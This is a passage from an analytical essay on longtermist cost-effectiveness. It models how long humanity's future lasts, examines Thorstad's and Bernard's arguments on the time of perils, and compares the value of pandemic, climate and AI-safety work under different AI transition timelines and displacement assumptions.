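Preventing a pandemic or a war before the transition lets humanity reach whatever comes after it. For a longtermist, nearly all the benefit comes from that future, and the survival multiplier measures it. The multiplier is 0.58 in the three-scenario example, so avoiding a catastrophe preserves, on average, 58% of the value of an aligned future. But the value of an aligned future is set at 1 by definition. Its actual value depends on how long that future lasts and how good it is.

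### How long the future lasts

Suppose that after the transition humanity faces the same chance, s, of an existential catastrophe every year, from any cause. Let L be the number of years it can expect to last. The current year counts as one. With probability 1 - s, humanity gets through it and then faces the same prospects again, so L = 1 + (1 - s) × L. Solving for L gives:

L = 1 / s

A later risk of 1% a year gives an expected survival time of 100 years, and 0.001% a year gives 100,000 years. The result varies a thousandfold with this input, which nobody can measure today.

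The table applies the formula to the three-scenario example. It assumes that ten billion people are alive at any time and that each lives for 100 years, so 100 million are born every year.

| Later yearly risk (s) | Expected years (L) | Lives in an aligned future | Future lives the 1% programme saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 billion | 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 billion | 11 million |
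| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 10^16 | 1.1 trillion |

The programme also saves about 1.5 million people alive today. If the later risk is 1% a year, these people outnumber the future lives saved, so the longtermist case adds less than the ordinary one. If it is 0.001% a year, the programme saves about 700 times as many future lives as present ones. The last row matches the 10^16 lives that Greaves and Tarsney use. That figure requires a yearly risk of about one in 100 million, unless the population becomes much larger, perhaps spread over many planets.

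Someone unsure about the later annual risk should average the expected survival times under each possible risk, not the risks themselves. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%, the average survival time is about 50,000 years. Averaging the two risks first gives 0.5%, which implies only 200 years. The lower risk accounts for most of the expected survival time even when it is unlikely. With a 1% chance of the lower risk, the expected survival time is still 1,100 years, 11 times what the higher risk alone would give.

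Changing L does not change the ranking of pandemic work and AI safety work within the aligned scenario, because both preserve the same future. It does affect how each compares with helping people now. It can also change the ranking of the two indirectly if the aligned future becomes much longer than the delayed one.

### Thorstad's argument about high risk

People who value survival this highly often believe that existential risk is also very high. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that these two beliefs are in tension. The paper starts with a model by Ord in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk, k. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction r raises the chance of getting through the century by r × k. Getting through is worth 1 / k centuries, by the formula above. The k's cancel, so the programme is worth r centuries at any level of risk.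 Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

If later centuries are better than this one, high risk makes the programme less valuable. Suppose the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth half a present century if the risk is 20%, and 50 present centuries if it is 0.2%. With a 20% risk and no growth in value, even a 10% cut in every future century's risk adds only five-ninths of a century's value.

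The time of perils hypothesis avoids this result because it assumes that the risk will fall. Thorstad models a perilous period with a 20% risk per century, followed by a much lower risk forever. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 20 perilous centuries |
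|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(Thorstad's text pairs 160 with a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16, as in the table.) The middle row is equivalent to a later risk of 0.001% a year.

Survival has a large value only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

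Someone who expects the AI transition within decades is in the first person's position. If the perilous period ends within this century, Thorstad's formula becomes r × k × (the value of this century and the later future), which is essentially the r × R × v used in the example. A proportional cut in risk is then worth more when current risk is higher. With ten perilous centuries, that holds only up to a risk of about 10% per century. For a funder with short timelines, the doubtful part of the hypothesis is therefore how far risk falls afterwards.

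Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a fall in risk and finds them all too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting to manage shared dangers. But China and India each contain over 15% of the world's people, so uniting would multiply their stake in survival by less than seven, while the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies that get richer gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis. However, the model treats consumption as the source of risk, while the dangers that worry most people come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards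 it.

The third reason is settling other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those are a tiny part of the total risk in Ord's estimates. A pathogen could travel to Mars with the colonists, and a hostile superintelligence could probably get there too.

Thorstad discusses AI only in a footnote, on the grounds that it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. A reader of Riley Harris's summary objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils, so leaving it out makes the target a strawman. Another reader defended the omission because the claim that AI will fix everything is popular in only a few circles and far from proven, but came to agree that it deserved more than a footnote. Thorstad's paper does establish that the high value of survival depends on a later fall in risk. If its other arguments are also right, that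 fall has to come from AI.

### Whether aligned AI would make the world safe

Carl Shulman, for example, thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. In his view, aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, cheap detectors and barriers would stop new diseases, and AI could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction more or less forever. He also points out that if the chance of reaching such a state is above 50%, civilisation's expected lifespan is nearly as great, on a logarithmic scale, as if reaching it were certain.

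*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) extends the trade-off between time for alignment and exposure to engineered pandemics to every other risk that superintelligence could remove. Delay lowers total risk if AI is dangerous enough compared with the other risks combined. In the example, leaving out the delay scenario, the chance of alignment is five in seven. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, one more year of waiting reduces that chance by 0.07 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers takeover risk by more than that. The guess from the debate about pausing AI, 0.01 to 0.1 points per year, includes values above and below this threshold.

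David Bernard's *Charting the precipice* (2023), written for Rethink Priorities, splits the AI version of the time of perils into 18 premises. Roughly, these are that risk is high now, that aligned AI would make it very low, that the future would then be long and good, and that morality requires us to add up future lives without discounting them much. If the premises are independent and each has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true is 0.56%. At 50% each, it is 0.00038%. Bernard concludes that it is reasonable to give this version a low probability.

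That calculation is an illustration, and Bernard warns against reading much into it. The premises overlap, since an AI able to stop engineered pandemics could probably also stop a rival AI. Splitting any claim into enough uncertain steps will also make it look improbable. The test is stricter than a funder of pandemic work needs, because five of the premises concern the danger from AI, and pandemic prevention is worth more if they are false. Others state the moral view that longtermist models already assume.

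Only five premises concern whether aligned AI would make the world safe and keep it so:

- The AI must be able to deal with the other existential risks. Bernard doubts this most for human conflict. A great-power war may be harder to prevent than a natural disaster, and AI might speed up an arms race. If biology favours attackers, stopping them could take more surveillance than people would accept. Developers might also limit an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, which could leave it too weak for the job.
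- It must stop anyone from later building a misaligned AI.
- It must stay aligned for as long as the future lasts, despite sabotage and gradual changes in its goals.
- No malicious or selfish group may gain control of it.
- No danger that nobody has thought of may be waiting.

If each of these five conditions has a 75% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 24%. At 50% each, it is 3%. Suppose that the later risk is 0.001% a year if all five hold and 1% if any fails. The expected length of the future is then about 23,800 years in the optimistic case and 3,200 in the pessimistic one, compared with 100 years if the risk is certain to be 1%. Allowing for Bernard's doubts makes the expected future 4 to 30 times shorter than assuming safety does, but still much longer than a century. A funder who accepts expected value should therefore still put a high value on survival. A funder who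 dislikes betting on a 3% chance can reject this conclusion, and Bernard points out that it doesn't follow under other decision theories.

Natural hazards matter less here than Bernard's discussion might suggest. Bernard notes that even advanced AI might be unable to prevent supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, but the record of human survival implies that the yearly chance of extinction from natural hazards is below 1 in 870,000. If these were the only remaining risks, humanity could expect to survive at least 870,000 more years. The expected length of its future therefore depends mainly on whether AI can stop people from destroying one another.

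For the future to be good, Bernard's list requires not only safety but also that future people have lives worth living, that farmed and wild animals don't suffer enough to outweigh the value of those lives, and that any conscious digital minds are treated well. A low later risk also makes a bad future last longer. An aligned AI that enforced an oppressive regime for 100,000 years would give v a large negative value, while the same regime with a 1% yearly risk would last about a century on average.

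If only aligned AI can make the world safe, the example's value of 0.5 for the delay scenario also needs to change. A world that never completes the transition and keeps a yearly risk of 0.1% would last 1,000 years on average, compared with 100,000 years for an aligned future with a yearly risk of 0.001%. If a year is worth the same in both, v for delay is 0.01. The survival multiplier then falls from 0.58 to 0.27, and the value of the 1% programme falls from 0.000109 to 0.000051. Nearly all of the remaining value comes from the aligned scenario, whereas more than half previously came from delay. A late but safe transition would restore most of the loss.

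### Whether survival leads to the best futures

Vasco Grilo disputes the assumption, shared by all these calculations, that when a programme makes extinction less likely, the probability it removes spreads over all other futures in proportion to their existing probabilities, including the very best ones. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024), Grilo argues that it would go almost entirely to futures only slightly better than the one avoided. If humanity was about to die out in 2049, the easiest improvement is for the last person to die in 2050. In Grilo's illustration, the added probability shrinks exponentially as futures get better, so it is practically zero for the best ones, which contain almost all the expected value.

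Grilo compares this to a pen that goes missing from a desk, which could in theory be as far away as light could have carried it, though one should look around the house first. Grilo adds that wherever people can measure an intervention's effects, as in global health, the effects seem to fade within decades or centuries. On this view, anyone who thinks that preventing a pandemic has effects lasting millions of years has to give evidence.

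Owen Cotton-Barratt replied by asking about medical care at birth, which takes up about a millionth of a life. Saving a baby then adds decades of life, because most of the danger is over once the baby survives. Cotton-Barratt also imagined a new risk with a 1% chance of ending the universe at once and no other effect. It would lower the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it must restore that 1%. Grilo accepted this but answered that such a risk would be practically impossible to remove, because risks get harder to reduce the shorter they last and the more they threaten.

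Fin Moorhouse also compared humanity to a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, whose only way out is a dangerous week on a raft and who can expect a normal lifespan after surviving it. Moorhouse agreed that humanity's position might not be like this, and added that the means of escape could themselves do harm. If the person could instead wait two months for a ship, that might be safer than the raft but ruin their health. Similarly, a world that prevented engineered pandemics through permanent mass surveillance might lose its best futures.

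The disagreement is about the risk in the years after an extinction is prevented. The chance of reaching the transition is the chance of surviving 2027, times the chance of surviving 2028 given that humanity survived 2027, and so on. Raising one of these chances raises the product unless others fall enough to offset it. Another reader put this to Grilo, who agreed that the objection implies a higher risk in later years, even for worlds that had survived until then. Grilo thinks moving probability to a slightly later extinction is much easier than moving it to a very good future, not that people would become worse at preventing disasters.

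That is hard to accept as a general rule, because it would require some mechanism that makes 2030 more dangerous whenever someone prevents a disaster in 2029. A weaker version is plausible. A world in which someone nearly released an extinction-level pathogen probably contains other people able to try again, so it may be more dangerous than an average one. In the example's aligned scenario, a world rescued in year five has five years left before the transition. For half of the rescued worlds to be lost in that time, the yearly risk would have to be about 13% rather than 0.1%. In the delay scenario, with 20 years left, about 3.4% a year would be enough. The objection is therefore stronger against programmes that stop a single attack than against ones that lower the danger for the whole period, and stronger when the transition is far away.

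Grilo's estimate of extinction risk lowers the result more than the objection does. Grilo puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million, which is 100,000 times lower than the example's window risk of 0.996%. Even if everyone accepted that survival leads to the best futures, a programme that cut such a small risk by 1% would be worth very little. Grilo also prefers to ignore effects after a fixed date, as Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model does. With a limit of 1,000 years, lowering the later yearly risk from 1% to 0.001% makes the future that counts 10 times as long, instead of 1,000 times.

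### How the date of the transition changes its worth

How good the world is after the transition may also depend on when it comes. MacAskill and Taylor estimated this effect in *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note Forethought published on 22 January 2026. They considered full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, assuming no AI takeover, they estimated the chance of avoiding each of four failures given that the earlier ones had been avoided, and multiplied the four chances. On this scale, a near-best future is 1 and AI takeover is 0.

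| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes for about a century | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values having power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
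| Value of the future without takeover | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, so the published 0.14 is slightly too low. Correcting it doesn't change the order of the dates.

"Extreme concentration of power" means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The last kind of failure includes people fixing their values too early, harmful ideas spreading, and groups with different values failing to reach bargains that suit them all.

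Both forecasters give the middle date the highest value. An early transition would probably be fast, which would make it easier for one government or company to gain overwhelming power. A late one would give China more time to catch up, and both think extreme concentration of power would be more likely if China led. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States wins the race at 95% for 2027, 80% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. One reader objected that the note barely explains why America would lose its lead. MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in the ranking and say they might have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day.

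The estimates of other catastrophes give a rough check on the hazard rate. If the transition comes in 2045 instead of 2027, Taylor's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe rises from 3% to 5%, and MacAskill's from 1.5% to 4.5%. Each extra year adds about 0.11 percentage points for Taylor and 0.17 for MacAskill, close to the 0.1% a year that the example assumes. But their estimates include disasters that humanity survives with worse values or less democracy, and MacAskill attributes only half of the loss to extinction. The extra years might also make the transition more or less dangerous.

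Most of the 3% and the 1.5% for 2027 must come after AI research is automated, since only a year is left before then. Spread over a century, they amount to about 0.03% and 0.015% a year. If those rates lasted forever, the expected future would last only about 3,300 or 6,600 years. Anyone who combines these figures with a future of 10^16 lives assumes that the risk falls again, by a factor of more than ten thousand, after the first century.

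Using these estimates in the three-scenario example requires removing the chance of avoiding other catastrophes, because it covers many of the same disasters as R. The other three chances give the value of the aligned scenario at each date, scaled so that 2035 is worth 1. Taylor's estimates give 0.76 for 2027 and 0.58 for 2045, and MacAskill's give 0.63 for both. If the window ends at the date of automation, it lasts one, nine or nineteen years. The table shows the value of the whole 1% programme, with the takeover and delay scenarios unchanged.

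| Date of aligned transition | Same value at every date | Taylor's values | MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.000064 | 0.000063 | 0.000062 |
| 2035 | 0.000104 | 0.000104 | 0.000104 |
| 2045 | 0.000153 | 0.000113 | 0.000118 |

If the aligned future were equally good at every date, moving the transition from 2035 to 2045 would raise the programme's value by 48%, because there would be ten more years in which to prevent a catastrophe. The rise is only 9% with Taylor's estimates and 14% with MacAskill's, because under both a later transition leads to a worse future. If the transition happens in 2027, the estimates hardly matter, because the delay scenario supplies over 90% of the programme's value.

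The date affects AI safety work much less. MacAskill and Taylor calculate that, to do the same good, this work would have to cut takeover risk by 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) in a 2027 scenario than in a 2035 one. They think researchers who can start immediately could plausibly achieve this, but that funders should focus more on the 2035 scenario because money takes time to spend well. For non-AI work in the aligned scenario, the proportional cut in risk would have to be 12 to 14 times as large in 2027 as in 2035, mainly because the 2027 scenario leaves only one year to prevent anything.

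The fourfold gap between Taylor's 0.27 and MacAskill's 0.068 for 2035 matters less for choosing between pandemic prevention and AI safety work. If takeover is worth 0, v multiplies the value of both in the aligned scenario, so it cancels in their ratio. It also cancels if delay is worth a fixed share of the aligned future. Taylor and MacAskill could therefore disagree about how good the future will be and still split a budget the same way, provided they agreed on the risks and on how much a dollar reduces each.

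## Subtracting what aligned AI would do anyway

If the AI transition goes well, AI may soon produce better vaccines, disease detectors and asteroid defences than people can build today. Some of a programme's later benefits would then happen without it. Displacement is the value the programme loses as a result.

Aligned AI may well end the risk of engineered pandemics after the transition, but pandemic work now can still matter by preventing extinction before then. If the transition comes in 2036, and in 2031 a stockpile of protective equipment stops an outbreak that would have killed everyone, the stockpile deserves credit for the whole future after 2031, including everything AI goes on to do. Aligned AI makes redundant only the protection that the stockpile would have given once AI's own defences were in place.

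### How many years count

A safeguard works for some number of years, its lifetime. AI replaces it only after the window, T, and after the further time that AI's solution takes to spread, since a vaccine design protects nobody until factories have made the vaccine and clinics have given it. The years that count are therefore:

counted years = the smaller of (lifetime) and (T + spread time)

With a ten-year window and a five-year spread, a safeguard that lasts 50 years is counted for 15 of them, or 30% of its lifetime, so displacement removes 70%. A safeguard that lasts ten years loses nothing. An insecticide-treated bednet, which lasts about three years, also loses nothing unless AI has dealt with malaria before the net wears out.

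Accounting for uncertainty about the transition date reduces the loss. The forecaster who gave the transition a 55% chance of coming in 5 years, 25% in 15 and 20% in 60 would count 10, 20 or 50 years of the same 50-year safeguard, depending on the date. The average is 20.5 years, or 41% of the safeguard's lifetime, whereas using only the median date would give 20%.

The 30% applies to the benefit over all 50 years. The formula for the 1% programme counts risk only up to the transition, so it already excludes the years that displacement removes, and multiplying its result by 30% would subtract them twice. However, the formula omits the spread time. Adding five years to the aligned scenario's window raises the programme's value by 23%, from 0.000109 to 0.000133. Modellers should not add the spread time if their T already runs until the old risks have gone.

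If an aligned transition were certain to come in ten years, a 15-year safeguard would be as good as a 50-year one, and a funder should buy whichever is cheaper. The three-scenario example includes a 30% chance of a delay, in which case protection is needed for decades, so the 15-year safeguard is worth a little over a quarter less than the 50-year one.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* treats displacement by transformative AI (TAI) as a reason for a higher discount rate. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, used a rate of 4% a year, partly to allow for events that could upend the world. A rate of 5% would lower the estimated value of its deworming charities by 19%, and a rate of 7% would lower it by 45-46%. A constant rate suits someone who thinks the transition is equally likely in every year, but it fits badly with a forecast that puts most of the probability within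 a decade. Adding three percentage points to the annual discount rate would still leave a 50-year safeguard with about 26 counted years, and reducing that to 15 would take an increase of between six and seven points.

Rethink Priorities (2026) uses a simpler method in the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among causes. If a worldview gives a 20% weight to a near-term AI catastrophe, the model cuts the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk by 20%. Using the same flat discount for displacement by aligned AI would be a mistake, because it would treat a bednet that lasts three years and a safeguard that lasts 50 years alike.

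### The bottleneck argument

In 2025 Rethink Priorities set out the reasoning behind the claim that AI makes other work useless:

1. The AI transition is a bottleneck through which the value of the future flows, and other causes have no significant independent effect on the future.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the transition go well.
3. The only effective way to do that is direct work on AI, such as safety and alignment.

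It follows that only direct work on AI is effective. Rethink Priorities admits that many people hold a weaker view, and that "effective" is vague.

The first half of premise 1 is close to true in a longtermist model, where nearly all the value comes after the transition. But humanity has to reach the bottleneck first, and in the example a non-AI catastrophe prevents this in 1.87% of worlds. Work that lowers this percentage has an independent effect on the future. Someone who accepts Grilo's estimate of extinction risk, about 1 in 10 million over ten years, could still defend the premise, because there would be almost no risk to reduce.

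Rethink Priorities objects to premise 1 on other grounds. It expects the AI transition to be many events spread over time and place, with different effects in each. It cites Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the world would see the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century. None of these happened, and conventional weapons, diplomacy and treaties still mattered after the atomic bomb. However, one failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, which, unlike a bomb, could do the work of scientists and diplomats.

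Rethink Priorities objects to premise 3 because work on AI may fail or do harm. People worried about AI risk founded and funded some of the companies that sped up AI. Work outside AI may also help the transition go well, but nobody has good estimates of how much, as with the effect of biodefence on takeover risk.

### Which projects AI could take over

After a solution is invented, it has to be made reliable and then put into use. Rethink Priorities lists obstacles that intelligence alone may not remove, including hardware, energy, data that takes years to collect, and old systems that don't work with new ones. Laws can block a solution too, and an aligned AI might obey them. HIV treatment shows how much can depend on politics. Very good drugs exist, but political changes in the United States took away much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them.

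Rethink Priorities turns this into a test of whether AI could solve a problem without help. AI would find it harder to complete a project alone if the project needs independent scientific, economic, political or cultural successes. Rethink Priorities is most confident about AI's scientific abilities, expects economic gains as well, and is much less sure that AI will move politics or culture in a good direction. It also considers how soon the project would produce benefits and whether opponents will use AI. For example, meat companies will use AI to defend factory farming, but no industry will use it to defend malaria.

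The table applies the test to four projects over a ten-year window. The lifetimes and spread times are invented. The last column shortens every spread time to one year.

| Project | Lifetime (years) | Spread time (years) | Counted years | Share counted | Share with a one-year spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine platform | 20 | 3 | 13 | 65% | 55% |
| Arms control treaty | 15 | 10 | 15 | 100% | 73% |
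| Emissions cuts | 100 | 20 | 30 | 30% | 11% |
| Asteroid detection | 100 | 5 | 15 | 15% | 11% |

A vaccine platform is a method that scientists can adapt quickly to a new virus. AI should be good at designing one, so a better platform would probably follow soon after the transition. Human trials, building factories and persuading people to accept the vaccine would still take time. Terrorists could also use AI, which makes an existing platform more useful in the meantime.

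A treaty depends almost entirely on politics. AI could help inspectors count warheads, but each government would also use AI to seek a military advantage, and a superintelligence serving one of them might advise against signing. In the main case, displacement does not reduce the treaty's value because the treaty expires before displacement would begin.

Emissions cuts lose more value than the table shows. AI could make clean power cheap, though people would still have to rebuild power stations and steelworks, and fossil fuel companies would have AI too. The table treats every year alike, but most of the benefit of cutting emissions now comes decades later, when AI might be able to remove carbon dioxide from the air. This doesn't apply to cuts that keep the climate from passing a point of no return during the window. One reader of Rethink Priorities' analysis suggested that climate funders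 who expect AI soon should put more into adaptation, for example to extreme weather striking several continents at once.

Asteroid detection is the easiest of the four areas for AI to take over, because it needs telescopes and computing and nobody opposes it. A survey finished today would stay useful for about a century, but AI could repeat it soon after the transition, and the chance of an impact in the meantime is tiny.

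The share of a project's years that is counted reflects only how much aligned AI would do anyway. A treaty that keeps all its years may still do less good per dollar than a vaccine platform that keeps 65% of its years, if the treaty lowers the risk by less or if nobody signs it.

Some people think even these spread times are too long. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post addressed to animal advocates, argues that the only plausible futures are ones where AI progress slows or stops and ones where superintelligence changes the world so radically that today's political obstacles no longer matter. It rejects the idea that AGI would mainly speed up research, because AGI could also do the jobs of campaigners and policy experts. It also describes AIs that think a hundred times faster than people and could fit 500 years of technological progress into about five.

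That view would shorten the spread times, as in the last column, but the treaty and the vaccine platform still keep more than half their years there. It would not affect the future in which progress slows or stops. Displacement is small or absent in that future, which already supplies more than half of the programme's value in the three-scenario example. Even according to the post, traditional advocacy makes sense for people who expect AGI to take a long time.

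A funder persuaded that aligned AI would displace this work might also wait to spend the money until after the transition. For nuclear war and pandemics, that would mean forgoing the work beforehand, when it matters. Rethink Priorities adds that experts leave a field when funding stops, so few might remain to use what AI made possible.

### Undercut or outweighed

In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, the AI safety researcher Shah agrees that much other work is about as valuable as it was before AI, but thinks AI matters so much more than that work that displacement is the wrong thing to argue about.

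Hayley Clatterbuck, who answered for Rethink Priorities, accepted that if AI always outweighed other projects, it would hardly matter whether it undercuts them, but she doubted that it always does. The choice also depends on what other funders are doing and what a person is good at. Shah replied that AI undercuts some projects and very plausibly outweighs nearly all of them, and that few ideas look much better after accounting for AI.

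The example supports Shah on the size of the gap. Without displacement, the 1% programme would be worth about 0.0003 if it protected the aligned scenario for 50 years. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0099, about 33 times as much. Displacement therefore can't be the main reason for preferring AI safety in this model.

Clatterbuck gives a good example of how AI can make other work more valuable. Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons do little good while hardly anyone knows how to make one, but they stop more attacks if AI spreads that knowledge. This gain can outweigh the loss of a safeguard's later years. If a 50-year safeguard is useful for only 15 years, it is still worth as much as it would be without AI if AI makes each of those years 3.3 times as dangerous. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute implied a fivefold rise in epidemic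 risk without new safeguards, which would make the 50-year safeguard worth 1.5 times its value without AI. With the safeguards in the survey, the rise was only about a third, and the 50-year safeguard would keep 40% of its value.

The reader who suggested that other causes lose 50-90% of their value, a range that includes the 70% loss in the worked case, thought this enough to justify moving a lot of money. How much should move depends on how fast returns fall as spending grows. Suppose that doubling the spending on a cause halves the good done by the next dollar, and that a funder had rightly split a budget equally between AI safety and other risks before allowing for displacement. The share for other risks should then fall to 33% after a 50% loss, 23% after a 70% loss and 9% after a 90% loss. Under these assumptions, the reader is right that a partial loss can justify moving a lot of money,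 but even a 90% loss doesn't justify dropping the other causes.

Clatterbuck accepted that the chance of AI solving a problem can take "chunks out of the expected value" of many projects, but would not replace "AI makes other work useless" with a standard 50% cut, since AI may make some problems worse or raise the stakes of present decisions. Those are fair reasons to estimate each project separately, but not to expect the average loss to be small.

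Funding has already started to shift toward AI. One commenter thought that funding for non-AI existential risks had fallen dramatically while funding for global poverty and animal welfare had held up, and suggested keeping nuclear and pandemic work steady because AI could increase both dangers. Clatterbuck replied that when funders treat all existential risks as one cause with a fixed budget, every dollar for AI comes out of the others. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, has since launched a Transformative AI Fund that for now supports nuclear and biosecurity work only where it overlaps with AI. Other funders could fill the gap, but someone who reasons from displacement should look for shortfalls first in nuclear and pandemic work, where the years before the transition matter most.

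### Whether AI safety work is displaced too

Rethink Priorities argues that if aligned AI will solve everything, it will also solve AI safety, so the argument would count against the AI safety work it is supposed to favour. This is only partly right, because aligned AI could end pandemic risk after the transition but would come too late to make the transition safe. In the takeover scenario, which AI safety work is meant to prevent, there is no aligned AI to do the work.

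However, AI systems available before the transition could displace present safety research if they did it faster and better than people. Jan Wehner has estimated how easy different kinds of research will be to automate and expects AI to speed up capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, before it speeds up safety research. Wehner's main reason is that capabilities researchers get clearer signals of success. Shah disagrees, partly because measuring what a powerful AI can do may require giving it long tasks. Safety researchers can't run the most direct test of alignment, which would be to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it did, so they rely on substitutes, many of which are quicker. If Shah is right, AI could displace more of today's safety work than Wehner expects.

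Safety work can also go out of date. A vaccine stockpile protects people in every year of the window, while an alignment method does most of its good around the transition, when AI is powerful enough to take over. A method that suits only the models of 2026 will do little good if the transition comes in 2040, so its expected value falls as timelines lengthen. Training researchers, or passing laws that will still apply to later systems, is less likely to go out of date.

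A fair comparison subtracts displacement from both kinds of work. Suppose present work would cut takeover risk by one percentage point, but AI researchers would have achieved 90% of that cut before the transition anyway. Present work then accounts for only 0.1 points, worth 0.00099 in the example. That is still about nine times the value of the 1% programme, so even 90% displacement of safety research would not by itself reverse the ranking, though a difference in cost could.

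## Valuing work if the transition is delayed or partial

In the three-scenario example, the delay scenario has only a 30% probability but accounts for 54% of the 1% programme's value. This is because its window lasts 40 years instead of ten and carries a risk of 3.9% instead of 1.0%.

If the other scenarios would arrive sooner, delay can account for most of the programme's expected value at a lower probability. For example, if the odds of alignment to takeover stay at five to two but both would arrive within two years, delay supplies half of the value when its probability is 7%, and 60% when its probability is 10%. A funder who is 90% sure of a transition by the end of 2028 would therefore still get most of the programme's expected value from scenarios where it doesn't happen by then.

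That result assumes a delayed future is worth 0.5, but its worth, v, depends on the kind of delay. With a 10% chance of delay, the delay scenario accounts for less than half of the value if v is below about 0.33. It accounts for only 3% if v is 0.01, the figure for a world that never becomes safe because only aligned AI could make it safe.

### Slowdown, stall and patchy transition

In a deliberate slowdown, governments or companies hold AI back when they could go faster. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, but does not predict, a slowdown called Plan A, in which the United States and China act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead. In the model,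 a slowdown like this gives T = 14 and v = 0.85. Its effect on the yearly risk is unclear. A deal between the two countries should make nuclear war less likely, but AI would still reach the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s under Plan A, and Kokotajlo thinks attackers may have the advantage over defenders in biology.

In a technical stall, progress stops because the methods stop working. T grows by decades and v falls, since nothing arrives to make the world safe. The yearly risk stays closer to its present level but still changes somewhat, because Kokotajlo expects even today's AI to change the world about as much as the internet did over 20 years. He thinks a stall is unlikely. Skeptics have repeatedly predicted that deep learning would stop improving, and by his account researchers overcame every barrier the skeptics named within a couple of years. The most plausible remaining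 barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do, but this matters less in AI research, where companies can generate data in bulk.

In a patchy transition, AI transforms much of the economy but leaves nuclear weapons and pathogens under human control. T then differs between hazards. For example, AI might map every dangerous asteroid by 2036 while governments still control their warheads in 2066. The yearly risk also rises, because AI speeds up biology without being able to police it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats regulation as a very strong reason to expect AI's effects to lag its abilities by more than three years. But it also says that a capable AI could install itself in a company and train the staff, and predicts that this will outweigh everything else once AI is superintelligent. A patchy transition that lasts 40 years therefore probably requires AI that stays below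 superintelligence, or governments determined to keep it away from their arsenals.

The table puts each version into the example in turn, with the whole 30% probability of delay.

| Version of delay | T (years) | Yearly risk | v | Value of the 1% programme | Share from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate slowdown | 14 | 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.000085 | 42% |
| Technical stall | 40 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.000109 | 54% |
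| Patchy transition | 40 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.000165 | 70% |

The slowdown adds the least because it ends soonest. Even so, a slowdown world is worth about 1.7 times as much to the programme as a world that goes straight to the transition in ten years, with the same five-to-two odds of alignment. Most of the difference comes from the longer window, and the rest comes from the better odds of a good outcome.

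### Why climate and asteroid work depends on a stall

Some programmes are worth almost nothing over a short window because their protection comes late. Asteroid defences take years to build. Emissions cuts act slowly, and the danger they reduce grows as carbon dioxide accumulates. Suppose that asteroid and volcano defences take five years to build, and that annual climate risk starts near zero and rises linearly, totalling Ord's 1 in 1,000 over the century. A 40-year window then contains 16 times as much climate risk as a ten-year one, compared with about four times as much for a constant risk.

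| Programme | Value of a 1% cut (millionths of an aligned future) | Share from delay | Share from delay if the other scenarios take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic stockpile that works at once | 37 | 54% | 86% |
| Asteroid and volcano defences | 0.08 | 68% | 100% |
| Emissions cuts | 0.29 | 83% | 99% |

These figures use Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and climate change, and a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks together. A 1% cut in pandemic risk is worth more than a hundred times as much as a 1% cut in climate risk, so climate work would have to cost far less for each 1% cut to compete on long-run value.

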